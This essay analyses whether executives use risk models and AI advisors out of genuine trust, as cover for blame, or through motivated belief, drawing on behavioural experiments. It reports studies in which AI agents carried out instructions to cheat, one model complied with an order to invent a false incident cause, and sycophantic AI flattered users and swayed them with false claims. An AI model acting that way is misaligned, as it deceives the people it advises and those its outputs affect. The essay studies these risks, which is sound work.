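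The AI agents were much more obedient than the humans, carrying out about 60 to 95 percent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible. Humans carried out about 25 to 40 percent, even though refusing cost them money. An executive who tells an analyst to produce a false figure risks a refusal and creates a witness, and using an AI system instead may reduce both risks. But Köbis and colleagues noted that delegating to a machine may also leave more evidence. They tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have since overtaken all four, so the rates may now differ.

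Handing decisions to machines can make people less selfish. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found this effect in a game where members of a group must contribute money to avoid a shared loss. Using an agent may help because players commit to contributing in advance, which removes the temptation to hold back later.

### Do observers excuse people who follow AI advice?

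In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), evaluators could give up some of their own money to punish people who had received advice from an AI system, advice from another person or no advice. The evaluators punished selfish behavior less if the advice had recommended it, and more if the advice had recommended generosity. Punishment did not differ significantly between AI and human advice.

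Advice is therefore a useful excuse only when it supports what a person wants to do. An executive who makes a risky trade may get some protection from blame if a model's result supported it, but may be worse off than with no model if the result was unfavorable. So an executive who cares about blame has a reason to find out informally what a model's result will be before ordering an official one.

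Evaluators held selfish people more responsible for following AI advice than for following human advice, but punished both groups equally. Leib and colleagues had expected human advice to reduce punishment more, since people tend to think a human adviser acts more intentionally than a machine and so deserves more of the blame.

Blaming an AI system also doesn't necessarily reduce the blame on the person who used it. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), people rated how much a human and an AI were to blame for the same harm. The AI's average rating rose from 25.3 when the human had moderate control to 57.2 when the human had little, but the human's fell only from 93.8 to 86.5.

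People may feel less responsible even if others still blame them. In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 participants supervised a simulated autonomous drone in ten critical situations. Each situation had six possible actions, but a decision support system limited some participants to one. These participants felt less morally responsible if the drone crashed, but they didn't hold the AI or its developer any more responsible.

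In these three experiments, the researchers decided who would get help from an AI, so the results can't show whether people would choose AI for protection from blame. Leib and colleagues cite a study of this kind of choice by Aschauer and others, in which experienced managers who wanted to share responsibility for a decision preferred advice from humans to advice from algorithms. This suggests that managers think about blame when they choose an adviser, but that an algorithm isn't their first choice for avoiding it.

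### How far do the results apply to executives?

The unfair split in Bartling and Fischbacher's game was worth about $10 more to the dictator than the fair one, while an executive's bonus could be worth millions. Larger sums could make people more eager to avoid blame, but they also give people more reason to check whether a model is right. Results from small-stakes games still have some value. Köbis and colleagues point to research showing that people who cheat in die games are also more likely to dodge fares and use deceptive sales practices.

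A bigger difference is that delegating in Bartling and Fischbacher's game had no practical benefit, because the second player knew nothing the dictator didn't. This makes the wish to avoid blame easy to isolate, but the size of its effect in the game can't be used to estimate its effect in banks. If 90 percent of executives would use a risk model for its information alone, a wish to avoid blame could explain the decision to use one for at most the remaining 10 percent. It could still affect which model executives chose and how closely they questioned it.

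The dictators also knew exactly who would lose and how much, so they couldn't have persuaded themselves that 1 point was as good as 5. An executive buying AAA mortgage securities was taking a tail risk and may have sincerely believed that nobody would be harmed. The experiments show that many people will use cover if they know they are doing something others will resent, but they don't show that bank executives knew they were doing such a thing.

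Some businesses openly sell protection from blame. Bartling and Fischbacher quote the McShane Group, a consulting firm that supplied temporary executives to troubled companies. The firm advertised that these executives could make unpopular decisions and then leave, so that the permanent leaders would be "untainted by any residual negative feelings".

It offered them a person, which fits both the managers' preference for human advisers and the weaker protection from blame that dictators got from a die. An executive looking for cover might therefore want a respected risk officer to vouch for the model. American law gave directors a similar reason to do this, since it protected them when they relied on qualified experts.

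## Can a convenient belief in a model be sincere?

A motivated belief is sincere, but pay or pride has helped to form it. Bankers whose bonuses depend on mortgage securities may read a warning about those securities more skeptically than they would with nothing at stake, and may honestly conclude that the warning is weak.

### Do stakes change what people believe?

Experimenters can test whether a convenient belief is sincere because they know what their participants ought to believe. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) describes a study in which Eil and Rao gave people several rounds of information about how they ranked in intelligence or looks, and paid them for accurate estimates of their rank. The participants adjusted their estimates almost correctly after good news but too little after bad news. When the researchers assigned the ranks at random, so that a low rank was no reflection on anyone,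 the bias disappeared. Möbius and others got a similar result with intelligence. In both studies, a significant share of participants paid to avoid learning their exact score.

Mayraz tested a motive closer to a banker's, money instead of pride. He assigned people to buy or sell at a future price and asked them to predict that price. Their predictions varied with what they stood to gain, even though he paid them to be accurate.

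Professionals seem to do something similar. Choi and Lou found that mutual fund managers traded more boldly after a year of beating the market, but didn't become more cautious after a year of trailing it. The bolder trading hurt their later results.

These studies make it plausible that bankers leaned towards convenient conclusions. They don't show that such a bias could keep them from seeing a risk as large as the one in UBS's $50 billion of super-senior tranches, especially when colleagues could have corrected them.

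### How denial spreads through a group

Bénabou built a mathematical model to show why colleagues might make the bias worse. In the model, a team works on a shared project, such as a bank's mortgage business, and events unfold in this order:

1. Everyone gets the same news about the project, good or bad.
2. Each person either accepts bad news or explains it away.
3. Each person decides whether to keep investing.
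4. While they wait for the outcome, they feel hope or dread about it.
5. The outcome arrives, and each person's result depends on their own investing and on everyone else's.

Someone who explains away bad news feels hopeful while they wait, and pays for it later because they invested when they should have stopped.

In this invented example, the news is good 90 percent of the time. If everyone invests, each trader gets 4 points after good news and −6 after bad news. Half of a trader's result comes from their own investing and half from their colleagues'. Investing takes 1 point of effort, and a trader who stops investing gets 0 points from their own half. Hope and dread count for 0.8 times the result the trader expects. The table shows how one trader fares after bad news.

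| Colleagues | Trader | Effort | Hope or dread | Result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the news | Accepts it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accept the news | Denies it | −1 | +3.2 | −3 | −0.8 |
| Deny the news | Accepts it | 0 | −2.4 | −3 | −5.4 |
| Deny the news | Denies it | −1 | +2.4 | −6 | −4.6 |

A trader does best by facing the facts when colleagues are realistic, but does better by sharing their denial when they are not. The trader will lose 3 points from their investing either way, and a realist also has to dread the loss.

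Deniers feel less hopeful in the last row than in the second because they know their own habits. A trader who normally accepts bad news and remembers good news can be confident that the news was good, and so expects 4 points. A trader who always explains bad news away knows that remembering good news proves little, and so expects only 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 6 = 3 points.

When everyone denies the news, each trader ends up with −4.6 points instead of 0. A trader who was the only one to accept it would do even worse, with −5.4. But a trader who worked alone and bore the whole result would accept the news, because denying it would bring −3.8 and accepting it 0.

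Bénabou derived the condition for a group to be able to get stuck either way:

(1 − q) × (H − L) < (1 − a) × (−L)

Here q is the chance of good news, H and L are the results after good and bad news if everyone invests, and a is the share of the result that depends on a person's own actions. The right side is the damage that other people's denial does to one person. In the example, the left side is 0.1 × 10 = 1 and the right side is 0.5 × 6 = 3, so the condition holds. Even then, the weight people give to hope and dread has to be in the right range. In the example, everyone would face the facts if that weight were below about 0.67, and everyone would deny them if it were above 1.

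Denial can spread in this way when a project has a tail risk that everyone shares, but not when the project is safe enough. Bénabou gives the example of ordinary mortgages, which generally remain profitable in a mild recession. A colleague who is too optimistic about them still brings in some money, which makes the bad news easier to accept.

### What does this imply for banks?

A risk model could help denial survive by making it easier. Bénabou allows for the effort denial takes, including suppressing doubts and searching for reassuring evidence, but the table leaves this out. With colleagues in denial, the trader gains 0.8 points by joining them, so denial would collapse if the effort of explaining away the news subtracted more than that. Suppose it would subtract 1 point without a model, but only 0.2 with an official report that puts the risk close to zero. The whole team would then stay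 in denial because of the report, and all of them would cite it sincerely.

Bénabou's theory also changes what to expect from executives who have a lot of their own money invested in their bank. A large stake gives a cynic a reason to be careful, but it also makes bad news more painful, so it can push someone towards denial. Bénabou points out that employees of Bear Stearns held 30 percent of its shares until the last day, and that Enron's employees had on average 58 percent of their pension portfolios in Enron stock, and most never moved it. Some of these employees may just have neglected their savings, as many people do, or trusted what their managers told them.

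In a hierarchy, beliefs tend to spread downwards. A trader can lose their job because of a chief executive's mistakes, while one trader's mistakes usually do much less harm to the chief executive. The trader therefore has more reason to share the chief executive's optimism than the reverse. So when a chief executive says "my traders were confident", that confidence may have started with the chief executive.

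People in denial also have a reason to silence those who are not in denial. Bénabou shows that a group may want to protect dissenters before any news arrives, but unanimously want to ignore them once the news is bad. Merrill Lynch could have sidelined its risk manager John Breit for this reason even if everyone there believed the firm's models.

A more alarming warning may or may not help. If the bad result in the example were −12 instead of −6, the traders would lose too much from denial and would become realistic. But Bénabou shows that when people's outcomes depend very heavily on one another, worse news can drive a realistic group into denial.

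This differs from the copying that Scharfstein and Stein described, in which managers ignore their own information to protect their reputations. Bénabou's traders all have the same information and don't improve their reputations by agreeing. They copy one another's denial because each trader's denial makes the truth harder for the others to bear.

The theory is hard to test on a real bank because nobody can measure how much weight a trader gives to hope, and the same conditions can leave a group either realistic or deluded. Bénabou acknowledged that there was no formal study of motivated thinking at the level of a firm or market, and relied on case studies and official reports. People usually write those after a disaster, when warnings are much easier to recognize.

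### Beliefs that protect a self-image

People can hold on to a belief out of hope, but also because of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort they feel when a belief clashes with what they have done or how they see themselves. In *Psychologie des illusions financières*, an article in the French newspaper *Les Echos*, Landier and Thesmar (2008) used this idea to explain why some bank leaders had shown so little caution when their own fortunes were largely tied to their firms.

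A banker who has sold mortgage securities for three years may think of himself as honest. If the securities are dangerous, he has been harming his customers. He can accept this and feel ashamed, or he can decide that the evidence of danger is weak, which a respectable model gives him good reason to do.

The two explanations predict different behavior from an executive who championed the bank's risk model in public and then sold all their shares in the bank. After the sale, the executive would have less reason to keep believing in the model if they had believed out of hope, but as much reason as before if they had believed to protect their self-image.

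### The loan officers

In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2011) tested whether pay changes how bankers judge risk. They recruited just over 200 loan officers from Indian banks, half of whom had at least ten years' experience. The officers reviewed real applications for small business loans that a bank had already processed, so the researchers knew how the loans had turned out. Each batch of six contained four applications for loans that were repaid on time, one for a loan that went bad and one that the bank had rejected, but the officers didn't know this mix.

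Cole and colleagues assigned the pay schemes at random. The table shows how many rupees an officer earned for each decision. The typical officer's regular job paid about 125 rupees an hour, or $2.50.

| Pay scheme | Approved a loan that performed | Approved a loan that defaulted | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Strict | 50 | −100 | 0 |
| Volume bonus | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Under the baseline scheme, an officer who cared only about money would approve any loan with a better than 50 percent chance of performing. The strict scheme raises that threshold to 67 percent. Under the volume bonus, the same officer would approve every loan.

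The officers also rated each application from 0 to 100, with higher scores for safer loans. The ratings didn't affect their pay or commit them to a decision, and the researchers reminded them that the staff running the experiment would never review the ratings. The officers therefore had little reason to give false ratings.

The volume bonus raised the share of applications that officers approved by about 8 percentage points, from a little over 70 percent under the baseline. They still turned down about one in six, although each refusal cost them 20 rupees, so they cared about more than money.

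It is much less clear that the bonus changed the ratings. In one comparison, officers on the volume bonus rated loans about 0.15 standard deviations higher than officers on the baseline scheme, or roughly 2 points out of 100. Chance could fairly easily produce that difference. When Cole and colleagues allowed for differences between individual officers and individual loans, the difference fell to 0.006 standard deviations, while the effect on approvals hardly changed.

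The second comparison deserves more weight because it is about twice as precise, and random assignment means that both should give the same answer on average. The unadjusted averages aren't evidence of wishful thinking either, because officers on the strict scheme gave the highest ratings (74.0, against 72.5 for the volume bonus and 70.8 for the baseline). Cole and colleagues nevertheless concluded that volume incentives distort the perception of risk. In their introduction, they mention an effect of up to 0.3 standard deviations, about twice the largest figure in their table of results.

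Even if the ratings did rise, the officers may not have been fooling themselves. Cole and colleagues suggest that officers on the volume bonus might have looked less hard for problems, or might have feared for their reputations if they approved a loan they had rated badly. Raising a rating out of that fear would be a form of cover. They also suggest wishful thinking, which they note Nicholas Barberis and others had discussed in connection with American subprime lending. They couldn't tell which explanation was right.

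The experiment is therefore better evidence that pay changes what bankers do than that it changes what they think. If anything, it counts slightly against motivated belief, since the officers approved more loans without rating them much safer. But each session lasted only about an hour, and officers on the volume bonus earned the same whether a loan performed or defaulted, so they had little reason to convince themselves that it was safe. A trader who has built a career on mortgage securities has far more at stake. Researchers could get a clearer answer by paying officers for accurate ratings, as Mayraz paid for accurate predictions, while still giving them a bonus for volume.

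### Getting round a model with a clear conscience

Some people neither trust a risk model nor plan to use it as an excuse. Suppose a model leaves out a trader's hedge and far overstates the position's risk, so the bank cuts the trader's limit. The trader thinks this is unfair and splits the position between two accounts to stay under the limit. The trader doesn't trust the model, and could hardly blame it for a later loss after getting around the limit.

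The trader's convenient belief is about fairness. They may be right about the hedge but wrong to think that this entitles them to hide the position. Bénabou cites research on "ethical fading", the self-serving rationalizing that lets people do wrong without feeling that they have. He argues that such rationalizing, together with too much optimism, makes most corporate misconduct and fraud possible, and that bad incentives alone don't explain it.

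Investigators could mistake this trader for a cynic, because both conceal what they are doing. But a trader who resents a model will probably complain about it to colleagues and try to have it changed, while a cynic who uses one for cover wants others to keep respecting it.

### What would count against motivated belief?

Motivated belief fits the mixed evidence about bankers well. Executives who sold some of their shares but kept most may have had doubts that they mostly put aside. Mortgage managers who bought second homes near the peak may have talked themselves into believing in the housing market.

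Self-deception would also explain almost anything else the executives could have done. If they had sold nothing, one could say that they had deceived themselves completely, and if they had sold half, that the self-deception had begun to fail. An explanation that fits every result gains no support from any of them, so this one needs predictions that could turn out wrong.

The strongest evidence against an executive's sincerity would be private records of doubt from a time when she was expressing confidence in public. Suppose the head of a trading desk tells the board that the desk's AAA tranches are safe, and the same evening advises her brother to sell his. A motivated believer would have reassured her brother too. The two statements need to be about the same risk and close together in time, because people who are deceiving themselves can waver.

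Bankers' decisions can also reveal that they doubt the risk estimates they report. The German banks that Behn and colleagues studied gave regulators lower estimates of default risk for some borrowers, yet charged those borrowers higher interest. If the same people chose both figures, they had not persuaded themselves that the loans were safe. But if one department produced the estimates and another set the rates, the first may have sincerely believed its numbers.

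Another check is to compare the bankers with people who gained nothing from the belief. If those people were just as optimistic, the bankers' pay isn't needed to explain the mistake. Foote and colleagues argued that investors were also far too optimistic about house prices, although investors had money at stake too. Bénabou notes that analysts gave very low probabilities to bad scenarios even after prices had begun to fall nationwide. He sees this as a sign of motivated belief, but analysts who had never seen a national crash might have been just as slow to expect one without any such motive.

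A change in pay would best distinguish strategic cover, simple trust and motivated belief. Suppose a bank announces that its mortgage traders will receive their bonuses after ten years, and only if the securities have held their value. Traders who had been using the model as cover should want smaller positions almost immediately. Those who simply trusted it should change nothing. Motivated believers should start to find the old warnings more convincing over the following months, without having learned anything new about mortgages. To test this, researchers would need the traders' private estimates of the risk from before and after the announcement, and would have to pay the traders for accuracy to give them a reason to be honest.

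## Which motive leaves an executive more exposed to a persuasive AI advisor?

An AI advisor is an AI system that gives an executive recommendations and reasons in conversation. In 2007, someone at the bank had to explain and defend the figures its risk models produced, whereas an AI advisor can supply the figure, the argument for it and a reply to every objection. IMD's *Three key actions for COOs in the AI era* (2025) cites a May 2025 IBM study that found 61 percent of chief executives were adopting AI agents. The article also quotes Amar Bhidé, a Columbia professor who is skeptical of what chief executives say on the subject.

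An executive is more exposed to an AI advisor the wider the range of its bad advice they would act on, including advice they would still follow after being shown that the advisor was often wrong. Here, a believer is an executive who genuinely trusts the advisor, and a cover-seeker is one who uses it as strategic cover.

### How can an AI advisor persuade a believer?

Executives who trust an AI advisor act on its advice because they think it is accurate, so anything that makes the advice look accurate can sway them. Arguments, fluent writing and a record of success can all do this, even when the advice is wrong.

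In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people to test whether AI systems are more persuasive than skilled humans. In three of them, online participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems still moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers.

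Most of this advantage seems to have come from the amount of information the AI systems gave. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. The AI systems then did no better than the debaters, who by then had practiced against them.

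The claims didn't have to be true to change opinions, since the total number of claims predicted how far opinions moved better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also very bad at noticing false claims. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had made things up.

This is a bad sign for believers, whose main protection is their ability to tell a good argument from a poor one. But the participants were discussing public policy with a stranger, and nobody would hold them responsible for the result. Executives may also know more about their own business than the participants knew about policy, though knowledge helped only a little in the experiments. The AI systems led human persuaders by 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and by 7.0 among those who knew less.

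The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was human, whereas an executive would know the advisor is an AI. This difference may not matter much, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labeling a message as AI-written did not make it less persuasive.

The effect had mostly faded five to ten months later, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied to a follow-up survey. But an executive who signs a ten-year trade on the day of the conversation has committed the bank, even if the argument no longer seems convincing a few months later.

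In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI system gave about 15 pence more on average than those who had talked to a professional canvasser. So the AI systems changed what people did as well as what they said, though only for very small sums.

Fluent writing can also mislead people by making weak analysis look finished. In an experiment by the consulting firm BCG, participants who used GPT-4 on a business problem beyond the model's competence did 23 percent worse than those who worked without it. On a creative task that suited the model, users did 40 percent better. In discussing the experiment, Harvard Business School warns against trusting polished output too much. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones might solve the problem easily. But executives will face the same difficulty with any AI system that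 writes wrong answers as fluently as right ones.

A good track record can also mislead. heise online's *AI as boss* describes an experiment by researchers at Cambridge's business school in which 344 students and managers from a South Asian bank ran a simulated company in the American car industry. GPT-4o beat them on many measures but coped badly with unexpected events, so an executive who judged it by its results in ordinary years would have trusted it most just before a shock.

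AI forecasts may lean towards optimism too. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found that language models' forecasts gave too much weight to recent returns and were too optimistic compared with both past and later returns. Rewording the request did not easily correct this. The models also showed these biases although they "knew" the research on them, according to Princeton's summary (2026) of a talk by Green. A believer who asked such a model about house prices in 2006, after years of increases, might well have received a comforting answer.

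Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, so its effect on a believer depends on what the believer already thinks. If the believer doubts a bad project, a sycophantic advisor will agree with the doubts and do no harm. It becomes dangerous when the believer is already too enthusiastic. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which sycophantic AI made users more confident of their own position, and another, by Bo and others, in which such AI could stop users from correcting misconceptions in a technical task.

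*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that users trusted sycophantic AI more and preferred it. A friendly tone alone did not change their judgments of social situations, so the AI's agreement seems to have mattered more than its tone. A believer who sincerely wants the most reliable advisor may therefore choose the one that agrees with them most.

Few of these studies tested executives. The Cambridge simulation included bank managers, but it compared their decisions with the AI system's rather than testing whether they would take its advice. In *GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies* (2025), 130 mid-level managers at a large consulting firm judged research briefs that junior analysts had prepared with or without GPT. This is closer to how many executives encounter AI, through their staff's work, but the study tested how managers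 judged the briefs, not whether they would risk the company on them. The argument that executives can be talked into bad decisions therefore still depends on the assumption that they resemble other people.

### What does a cover-seeker need?

Executives seeking cover need a reason that they expect others, such as the board, to accept if the project fails. They don't have to find it convincing themselves.

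A persuasive AI advisor can therefore help an executive who seeks cover even if it doesn't change the executive's mind. If online participants couldn't pick out the false claims among 37 claims, busy directors may also miss false claims in a long AI-written case for a project.

How an executive words a question can also affect the answer. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) asked language models about business topics in two ways. One question was whether firms that had approved more projects and earned better initial returns after introducing AI could conclude that it had improved their investment decisions. The other was how to explain the benefits of AI to an investment committee to get its approval. The study reports that the models' caution about cause and effect depended on the context, and that helpfulness could override it. An executive would ask the first question to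 find out the truth and the second to produce a document for the board.

Cover-seekers can also choose their advisor. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, gave four AI models business tasks with a flawed instruction hidden in each:

- **A pointless goal.** A product meant to relieve loneliness around the world would count as widely adopted if it gained 100 users in its first month. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 Chat planned around this goal without questioning it.
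- **An impossible goal.** The company had to move half its customers from bottles to tubes without selling fewer bottles. DeepSeek accepted this, and GPT-5.1 pointed out the problem but tried to comply anyway.
- **A dishonest order.** The manager had to invent a plausible cause for an incident because the customer wanted a report quickly. Only DeepSeek complied.

Claude 4.5 Sonnet challenged all three instructions. A believer who tested the models first would have chosen Claude, while a cover-seeker could have gotten a plan for each of these tasks from DeepSeek. The study shows that models available at the same time can differ enough to make shopping around worthwhile. It is poor evidence of which company's models are safest today, because it used only one scenario of each kind and developers have since released newer models.

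Cover-seekers have little reason to check the advice they get, because finding a mistake would cost them their deniability.

All of this depends on the advice working as an excuse. It did to some extent in Leib and colleagues' experiment, but it might not in court.

### A worked comparison

The following figures are invented. An executive thinks that a project is worth −10 to the company, in millions of dollars, and an AI advisor puts its value at +40. A believer who gives the AI's estimate half the weight arrives at

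0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 40 = +15

and goes ahead. A cover-seeker asks what the project will do for them personally. They gain 3 from going ahead, counting pay and reputation together in some unit of their own. They think there is a 30 percent chance of failure. If the project fails, they will pay a personal penalty of 15 if they acted alone, or 5 if the AI advisor had backed the decision.

| | Believer (value to the company) | Cover-seeker (value to the executive) |
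|---|---|---|
| Before the AI's advice | −10, so rejects | 3 − 0.3 × 15 = −1.5, so rejects |
| After the AI's advice | +15, so goes ahead | 3 − 0.3 × 5 = +1.5, so goes ahead |
| After the AI's advice, if going ahead costs the executive 1 | +15, so goes ahead | −1 − 0.3 × 5 = −2.5, so rejects |

Both executives approve the project after hearing from the AI, but only the believer has changed their estimate of its chance of failing. In the last row, the project would harm the executive's own interests, perhaps by taking money from their division. The believer would still approve, but no argument could win over the cover-seeker, who would lose by going ahead even if the AI's backing removed the penalty completely.

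Half is a lot of weight to give an AI system. Ozturk Birim and colleagues cite studies in which algorithmic advice had a weight of 25 to 30 percent in the final decision. With those weights, the believer's estimate would be between +2.5 and +5, so they would still go ahead. They would reject the project only if they gave the AI less than 20 percent weight. A careful believer might do that, since an estimate so far from their own is a reason to ask whether the AI has misunderstood the project.

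The AI's backing changes the cover-seeker's decision only when their private gain from a project is between 1.5 and 4.5. Above that range they would go ahead without it, and below it they would refuse even with it. How many bad projects fall within the range depends mostly on how the company pays its executives.

### Why believers might be more exposed

An executive who genuinely trusts an AI advisor can be led to do almost anything it makes sound reasonable. They might approve a takeover that eliminates their job, or close a profitable business because of a faulty forecast. Anyone who could influence the advisor's answers, such as a supplier who wanted the company's business, could steer that executive's decisions. Executives who use the advisor for cover are protected in a crude but effective way, because they ignore any advice that doesn't benefit them.

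Disagreeing at first is not much protection against persuasion. Among participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments who initially opposed a policy, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI system ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of human persuaders.

Believers do change course when they see evidence of error, but with tail risk that evidence can take decades to appear. In the earlier example of a desk that insured securities, a badly wrong model had a 90 percent chance of going five years without a disaster. A believer could follow equally bad advice for just as long without seeing any sign that it was wrong.

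An AI advisor can also reduce the effect of contrary evidence. If a risk officer objects to a project, a believer will ask the advisor about the objection and may get, within seconds, a page of answers that the risk officer would need hours to check. Believers also repeat the advice sincerely, which can make them more convincing to colleagues than cynics would be.

### Why cover-seekers might be more exposed

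An executive seeking cover rejects bad projects that would hurt them personally but accepts those that would hurt only shareholders or lenders, which are the ones a bank most needs to stop. At a bank that pays a bonus for nearly every deal, such an executive would reject very few projects.

In the worked comparison, a cover-seeker without the AI's backing would go ahead if the chance of failure was below 20 percent (3 ÷ 15). With the backing, they would go ahead if it was below 60 percent (3 ÷ 5). If they had put the chance at 30 percent, proof that it was actually 60 percent would only make them indifferent. A believer shown that the AI's +40 was baseless would go back to −10 and stop.

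Cover-seekers also look for bad advice, whereas believers merely come across it. Suppose an AI advisor wrongly supports 20 percent of bad projects. A believer who asks once has a 20 percent chance of getting the wrong answer. A cover-seeker who asks five advisors, or words the question in five ways, has a much better chance of finding at least one wrong answer. If the answers are independent, the chance is

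1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67 percent

If developers cut the error rate to 5 percent, the believer's risk falls to 5 percent, but the cover-seeker can still find support for a bad project 23 percent of the time with five attempts and 40 percent with ten. Better AI therefore protects believers much more than cover-seekers. Advisors built from similar data tend to make similar mistakes, so their answers are not fully independent and shopping around is somewhat less effective than these figures suggest.

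A cover-seeker would stop if the board also learned that the AI advisor is unreliable. The advisor's support would then no longer be an excuse, so the penalty would go back to 15 and the project would no longer be worthwhile. Proof of error therefore deters believers whenever they hear it, but it deters cover-seekers only when the people who might punish them hear it too.

### How quickly do mistakes come to light?

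Both arguments can be right, because believers accept more kinds of bad advice and cover-seekers keep accepting it for longer. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an AI advisor recommends ten bad projects a month, three of which would benefit the executive. A believer approves all ten each month until someone shows that the advisor is wrong. A cover-seeker approves only those three each month but continues even after that, approving 36 in a year.

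If the mistake comes to light after two months, the believer stops after approving 20 bad projects, and the cover-seeker does more damage over the year. If it takes six months, the believer has approved 60 and does more damage than the cover-seeker. They do equal damage if the mistake lasts about three and a half months.

Cover-seekers are therefore likely to be the bigger worry in a business with quick results, such as online advertising. For mortgage securities, where losses may take years to appear, the believer's willingness to learn helps much less. But banks have tended to pay people for the trades that carried tail risk, so a cover-seeker there might approve nine of the ten rather than three, which would leave little difference between the two motives.

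Believers and cover-seekers differ more clearly in how much an advisor's persuasiveness matters. A dull advisor with a respectable name would serve a cover-seeker almost as well as a brilliant one, just as AAA ratings could have provided cover before 2007, but would be much less likely to win over a believer who had doubts. If AI systems keep getting more persuasive, the danger should therefore grow mostly among believers, while sycophancy and a wide choice of advisors make cover easier to find. The exception is a cover-seeker who has to get a project past a skeptical board, since a persuasive advisor could determine whether the board approves it.

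### Executives who want to be convinced

Like a plain believer, a motivated believer sincerely trusts the AI advisor and listens to its arguments, but gives more weight to the convenient ones.

Suppose that a motivated believer gives convenient advice half the weight and unwelcome advice only a tenth. If they start at −10 and the AI's estimate is +40, they arrive at +15 and go ahead, just as an ordinary believer would. Now suppose they start at +10 and the AI's estimate is −40. An ordinary believer would arrive at −15 and stop. The motivated believer arrives at

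0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−40) = +5

and goes ahead again. They would describe both decisions, quite honestly, as having taken the AI's advice into account.

A sycophantic advisor can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models a rational user whose AI system picks examples that fit the user's theory rather than examples that represent the world. The user treats each one as fresh evidence and becomes very sure of a belief with little support. In an experiment where people tried to work out the rule behind sets of numbers, a standard GPT model behaved much like one instructed to confirm the user's guess. People who saw random examples of the true rule had to face numbers that contradicted their guess, while the others could avoid them.

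Applied to an executive, the mathematics looks like this. Suppose that deals of a certain type either succeed 90 percent of the time or 50 percent of the time, and the executive thinks both are equally likely but favors the first. They ask for ten comparable deals, and the AI system chooses ten that suit the favorable theory, nine successes and one failure. If the ten were a fair sample, the odds in favor of the theory would become

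(0.9 ÷ 0.5)⁹ × (0.1 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 40 to 1

But the system would have chosen the same ten deals even if half of all such deals failed, so they provide no evidence. If half did fail, a fair sample of ten would typically include five failures, and the odds would be about 165 to 1 against the theory. The executive's only reasoning error was to assume that the examples were typical.

Motivated believers thus share the weaknesses of both other groups. Persuasion works on them, they drift towards agreeable advisors without thinking of it as shopping around, and they find reasons to discount proof of error. They are less exposed than plain believers to bad advice they don't want to hear. Unlike cover-seekers, they want the project to succeed, so clear enough evidence may eventually change their minds.

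Changhan Kim, the Krafton chief executive who wanted to avoid a payment of up to $250 million, is hard to place in any one group. According to the court's ruling, *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (Will, 2026), Krafton's head of corporate development, Maria Park, warned him on June 2, 2025 that dismissing the studio's leaders for cause would not cancel the payment and could lead to a lawsuit. Kim then asked ChatGPT, which answered that the payment would be "difficult to cancel". He complained to Park about it, and Krafton later seized control of the studio.

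Kim heard much the same unwelcome answer from a colleague and from an AI system, and neither stopped him. Someone who simply trusted the AI would have given up the plan. But Kim did not need ChatGPT mainly as an excuse either, since he wanted a strategy from it. He had told Park that being a "pushover" would even amount to a breach of duty for a director, which sounds as if he had persuaded himself that he was right. This is one case, and the judge did not need to decide how sincere he was about that. But it involves a real chief executive with a great deal of money at stake, which none of the experiments do.

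### Safeguards for each motive

Executives who genuinely trust an AI advisor need to know how accurate it is. A company could test the advisor on past decisions with known results, provided those results weren't in its training data. The test should include bad years, because GPT-4o's performance in the car simulation would have looked excellent without the shocks.

Executives could also write down their own estimate before they consult the AI. In the worked comparison, a written −10 followed by an approval at +15 would prompt colleagues to ask what information the AI had that the executive didn't. Shorter answers would also be easier to check. If a reviewer needs 20 minutes per claim, a case with 37 claims takes more than 12 hours and one with 12 claims takes four. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, limiting answers to roughly that shorter length also removed the AI systems' advantage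 over human experts.

A second opinion protects an executive who genuinely trusts an AI advisor only if it is independent. If two advisors are each wrong 20 percent of the time, both will be wrong 4 percent of the time when their mistakes are unrelated, but 20 percent of the time when they make the same mistakes. Chen and colleagues' evidence of optimism in language models suggests that a second chatbot may not be independent enough, so the second opinion should probably come from a person.

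Executives who get used to a flattering AI advisor may become less willing to ask colleagues for a second opinion. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared an AI system that supported users' views with a neutral one that presented several perspectives and, in two of its studies, with one that argued back. Over time, the supportive system made dealing with other people seem like harder work. A company that relies on second opinions may therefore have to require them.

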